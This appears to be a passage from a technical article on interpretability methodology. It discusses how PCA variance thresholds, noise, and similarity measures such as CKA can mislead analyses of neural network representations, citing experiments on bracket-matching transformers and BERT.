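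Noise can raise the estimate instead. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) averages each token's activations over a set of contexts, and the noise left in these averages adds roughly the same variance to every direction. Suppose ten directions in a 1,000-dimensional space have variance 1 and the rest have none. Noise with variance 0.01 in every direction raises the participation ratio from 10 to 39. It raises the number of directions needed to reach a 90% variance threshold from 9 to 800, because the noise makes up half the total variance.

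The size of this error can also differ between the models being compared. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the variance behind the noise differed by a factor of 700 between training runs. The paper corrects for this by splitting the contexts into two halves and computing the covariance between the halves' averages, so that unrelated noise cancels.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

A variance threshold can pass every check on familiar data and still discard something the model needs on other data. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on attention heads. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can attend to, and gives the most attention to the positions whose keys have the largest dot products with the query.

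The researchers trained small two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The head in the second layer does this by attending to a bracket at the right depth.

Friedman and colleagues collected this head's keys and queries on 1,000 training sequences and computed their main directions. They projected all keys and queries onto the top few directions and compared the simplified model's predictions with the original's. They fixed the number of directions rather than the share of variance, but a variance threshold that kept the same number would drop the same directions.

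With four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model agreed with the original nearly 100% of the time on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. Its attention tended to land an even number of positions away from the correct bracket. The top directions represented whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which rules out half the positions, but represented the exact depth less precisely.

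The original model also did worse on strings nested more deeply than any in training, with an accuracy of about 75%. At depths 11 and 12, it handled many cases that a simplified version with eight dimensions got wrong. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original generalizes.

The researchers then trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one head at a time, keeping 16 of its 64 dimensions, and counted only characters that the original model predicted correctly. The largest effect came from a head that seems to help copy words from earlier in the function. After they simplified this head, the model agreed with the original on 75% of characters in repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in the unfamiliar languages. Java functions with deeper nesting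 showed no clear gap, perhaps because code gives other clues about which bracket comes next.

These failures have two possible explanations, and the experiments don't distinguish between them. The 1,000 training sequences may have had almost no variation along the directions that the model uses for unfamiliar inputs, in which case a broader sample would help. A broader sample wouldn't help if the model instead represents some important features weakly on any text, as in the network where accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance with only the top two components.

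The models were also small, and nobody knows how large the gap would be in a modern language model. Friedman and colleagues suspect that simplifying a whole circuit at once would widen the gap. Either way, agreement on familiar text is weak evidence that an interpretation will predict a model's behavior in new situations.

### Similarity measures

Researchers also compare networks by computing how similar their activations are, and the most common measures have a soft version of the same cut-off built in. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) takes two matrices, X and Y, whose rows are two networks' activations for the same inputs, minus their means:

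CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of activations are the same up to rotation and overall scale, and 0 if they are uncorrelated.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, starting with those that explained the least variance. They used CKA, a measure of similarity between representations, to compare the resulting change with the typical difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting weights. The change exceeded that difference only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a probe for sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%).

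Two older measures responded sooner. Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other and measures the remaining difference, passed the baseline after about 85% of the components had been removed, when the probe's accuracy was 70%. A weighted form of canonical correlation analysis passed it after about 55% were removed, when accuracy was 75%. But the weighted measure was too sensitive to differences in random initialization. When two BERT models differed only in their initialization, it rated their seventh layers as further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

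Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out why CKA responds so late. If noise of equal variance replaces the k-th component of a dataset, the CKA between the old and new versions is approximately

1 − λₖ² / Σλᵢ²

CKA squares the variances, as the participation ratio does in its denominator. If noise replaced all 99 small directions in the 100-direction example, CKA would still be 0.9999, but normalized Bures similarity, a related measure that uses unsquared variances, would fall to 0.90.

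Cloos and colleagues also started from random noise and adjusted it to maximize its CKA with recordings from monkeys' brains. For one set of recordings, even when CKA was close to 1, a decoder recovered less information about the monkey's task from the adjusted noise than from the recordings.

Raju's tests show the strength and limits of this bias. In one synthetic dataset, the variances λᵢ were proportional to 1/i², so PC1 held about 61% of the total. Deleting PC1 reduced CKA to 0.27. Deleting everything except PC1 would leave CKA at about 0.96, because CKA after a deletion equals the square root of the share of Σλᵢ² that remains.

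In the dataset where 34 of 512 components accounted for 90% of the variance, Raju added noise only to the other 478. CKA stayed above 0.999 for noise scales up to 0.01, fell below 0.95 at 0.20, and approached zero at scales of 1 and above. CKA can therefore detect changes outside the top 90%, but strong noise also gives those components a large variance. The test doesn't show that CKA would detect a change in their content if their variance stayed small.

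### When a threshold is enough

Thresholds are popular partly because they need only one PCA and no further runs of the model. Even Cloos and colleagues, who warn against neglecting small components, used a 99% variance threshold on one dataset to speed up their calculations, which reduced 727 neurons to 448 components.

Dropping small components can also remove noise. When Cloos and colleagues dropped the smallest components from that dataset, a decoder's accuracy rose slightly. But to filter out noise, the threshold has to be below the share of variance that the signal holds. In the example with ten real directions and noise in all 1,000, a 50% threshold keeps exactly the ten real ones, while a 90% threshold adds 790 directions of noise. Choosing between them requires an estimate of the noise, which is rarely so obvious from a real model's spectrum.

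*Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) argues that a good similarity measure should respond to the loss of high-variance components but not low-variance ones. In an image classifier, the paper's measure passed the random-start baseline after 90% of the components were removed, compared with 99% for CKA. Ignoring low-variance components is reasonable if they are mostly noise, but the paper's test doesn't establish that they are.

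A variance threshold may be enough to answer a narrow question. Four dimensions described how the bracket model's attention head behaved on familiar patterns, but it would be a mistake to extend that description to other inputs without testing it.

### Other ways to choose a cut-off

Wang and colleagues set the cut-off by loss recovered, which at least ties it to the model's predictions. This keeps 39% of the directions in their attention outputs. A rule based on spread alone, which keeps every direction with a standard deviation above 1% of the largest, would keep 75%.

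A count based on loss can also be too high, because it still adds components in order of variance. If a model needed only the first and last of 100 components, the count would be 100. And like any test of average loss, it can miss damage on rare tokens.

Random subspaces of the same size show what result to expect by chance. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies the directions that distinguish eleven languages, compares its subspaces with PCA and random subspaces at eight sizes from 1 to 100 dimensions. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that activations projected onto a random subspace can reach a CKA of about 0.2 with those projected onto a probe's subspace, so a CKA of 0.2 could be mistaken for a finding without this baseline.

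A random subspace is a weak baseline for PCA. On average, k random directions out of d capture only k/d of the variance, while the top k principal components capture as much as any k directions can. If the PCA subspace preserves a model's behavior better than a random one does, ranking directions by variance is better than choosing them at random, but the discarded directions may still matter.

Tests on shifted data can reveal that kind of loss, as they did for the bracket model. But they cover only the shifts that researchers think to try, and the Java results show that a problem can appear under one shift but not another. When a simplified model fails, recomputing the components with some of the new data included is also a useful check. If the failure disappears, the original sample was too narrow.

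Researchers who publish the whole spectrum don't have to choose a percentage. Readers can then compute any of the counts, provided they also know the texts, layer, excluded tokens, sample size and whether the researchers subtracted the mean. The tail of the spectrum still has to be interpreted carefully, because a finite sample exaggerates the differences between variances. Even if every direction had the same true variance, some would have a larger measured variance than others. The spectrum also doesn't measure sensitivity, so two networks with identical spectra could depend on entirely different components.
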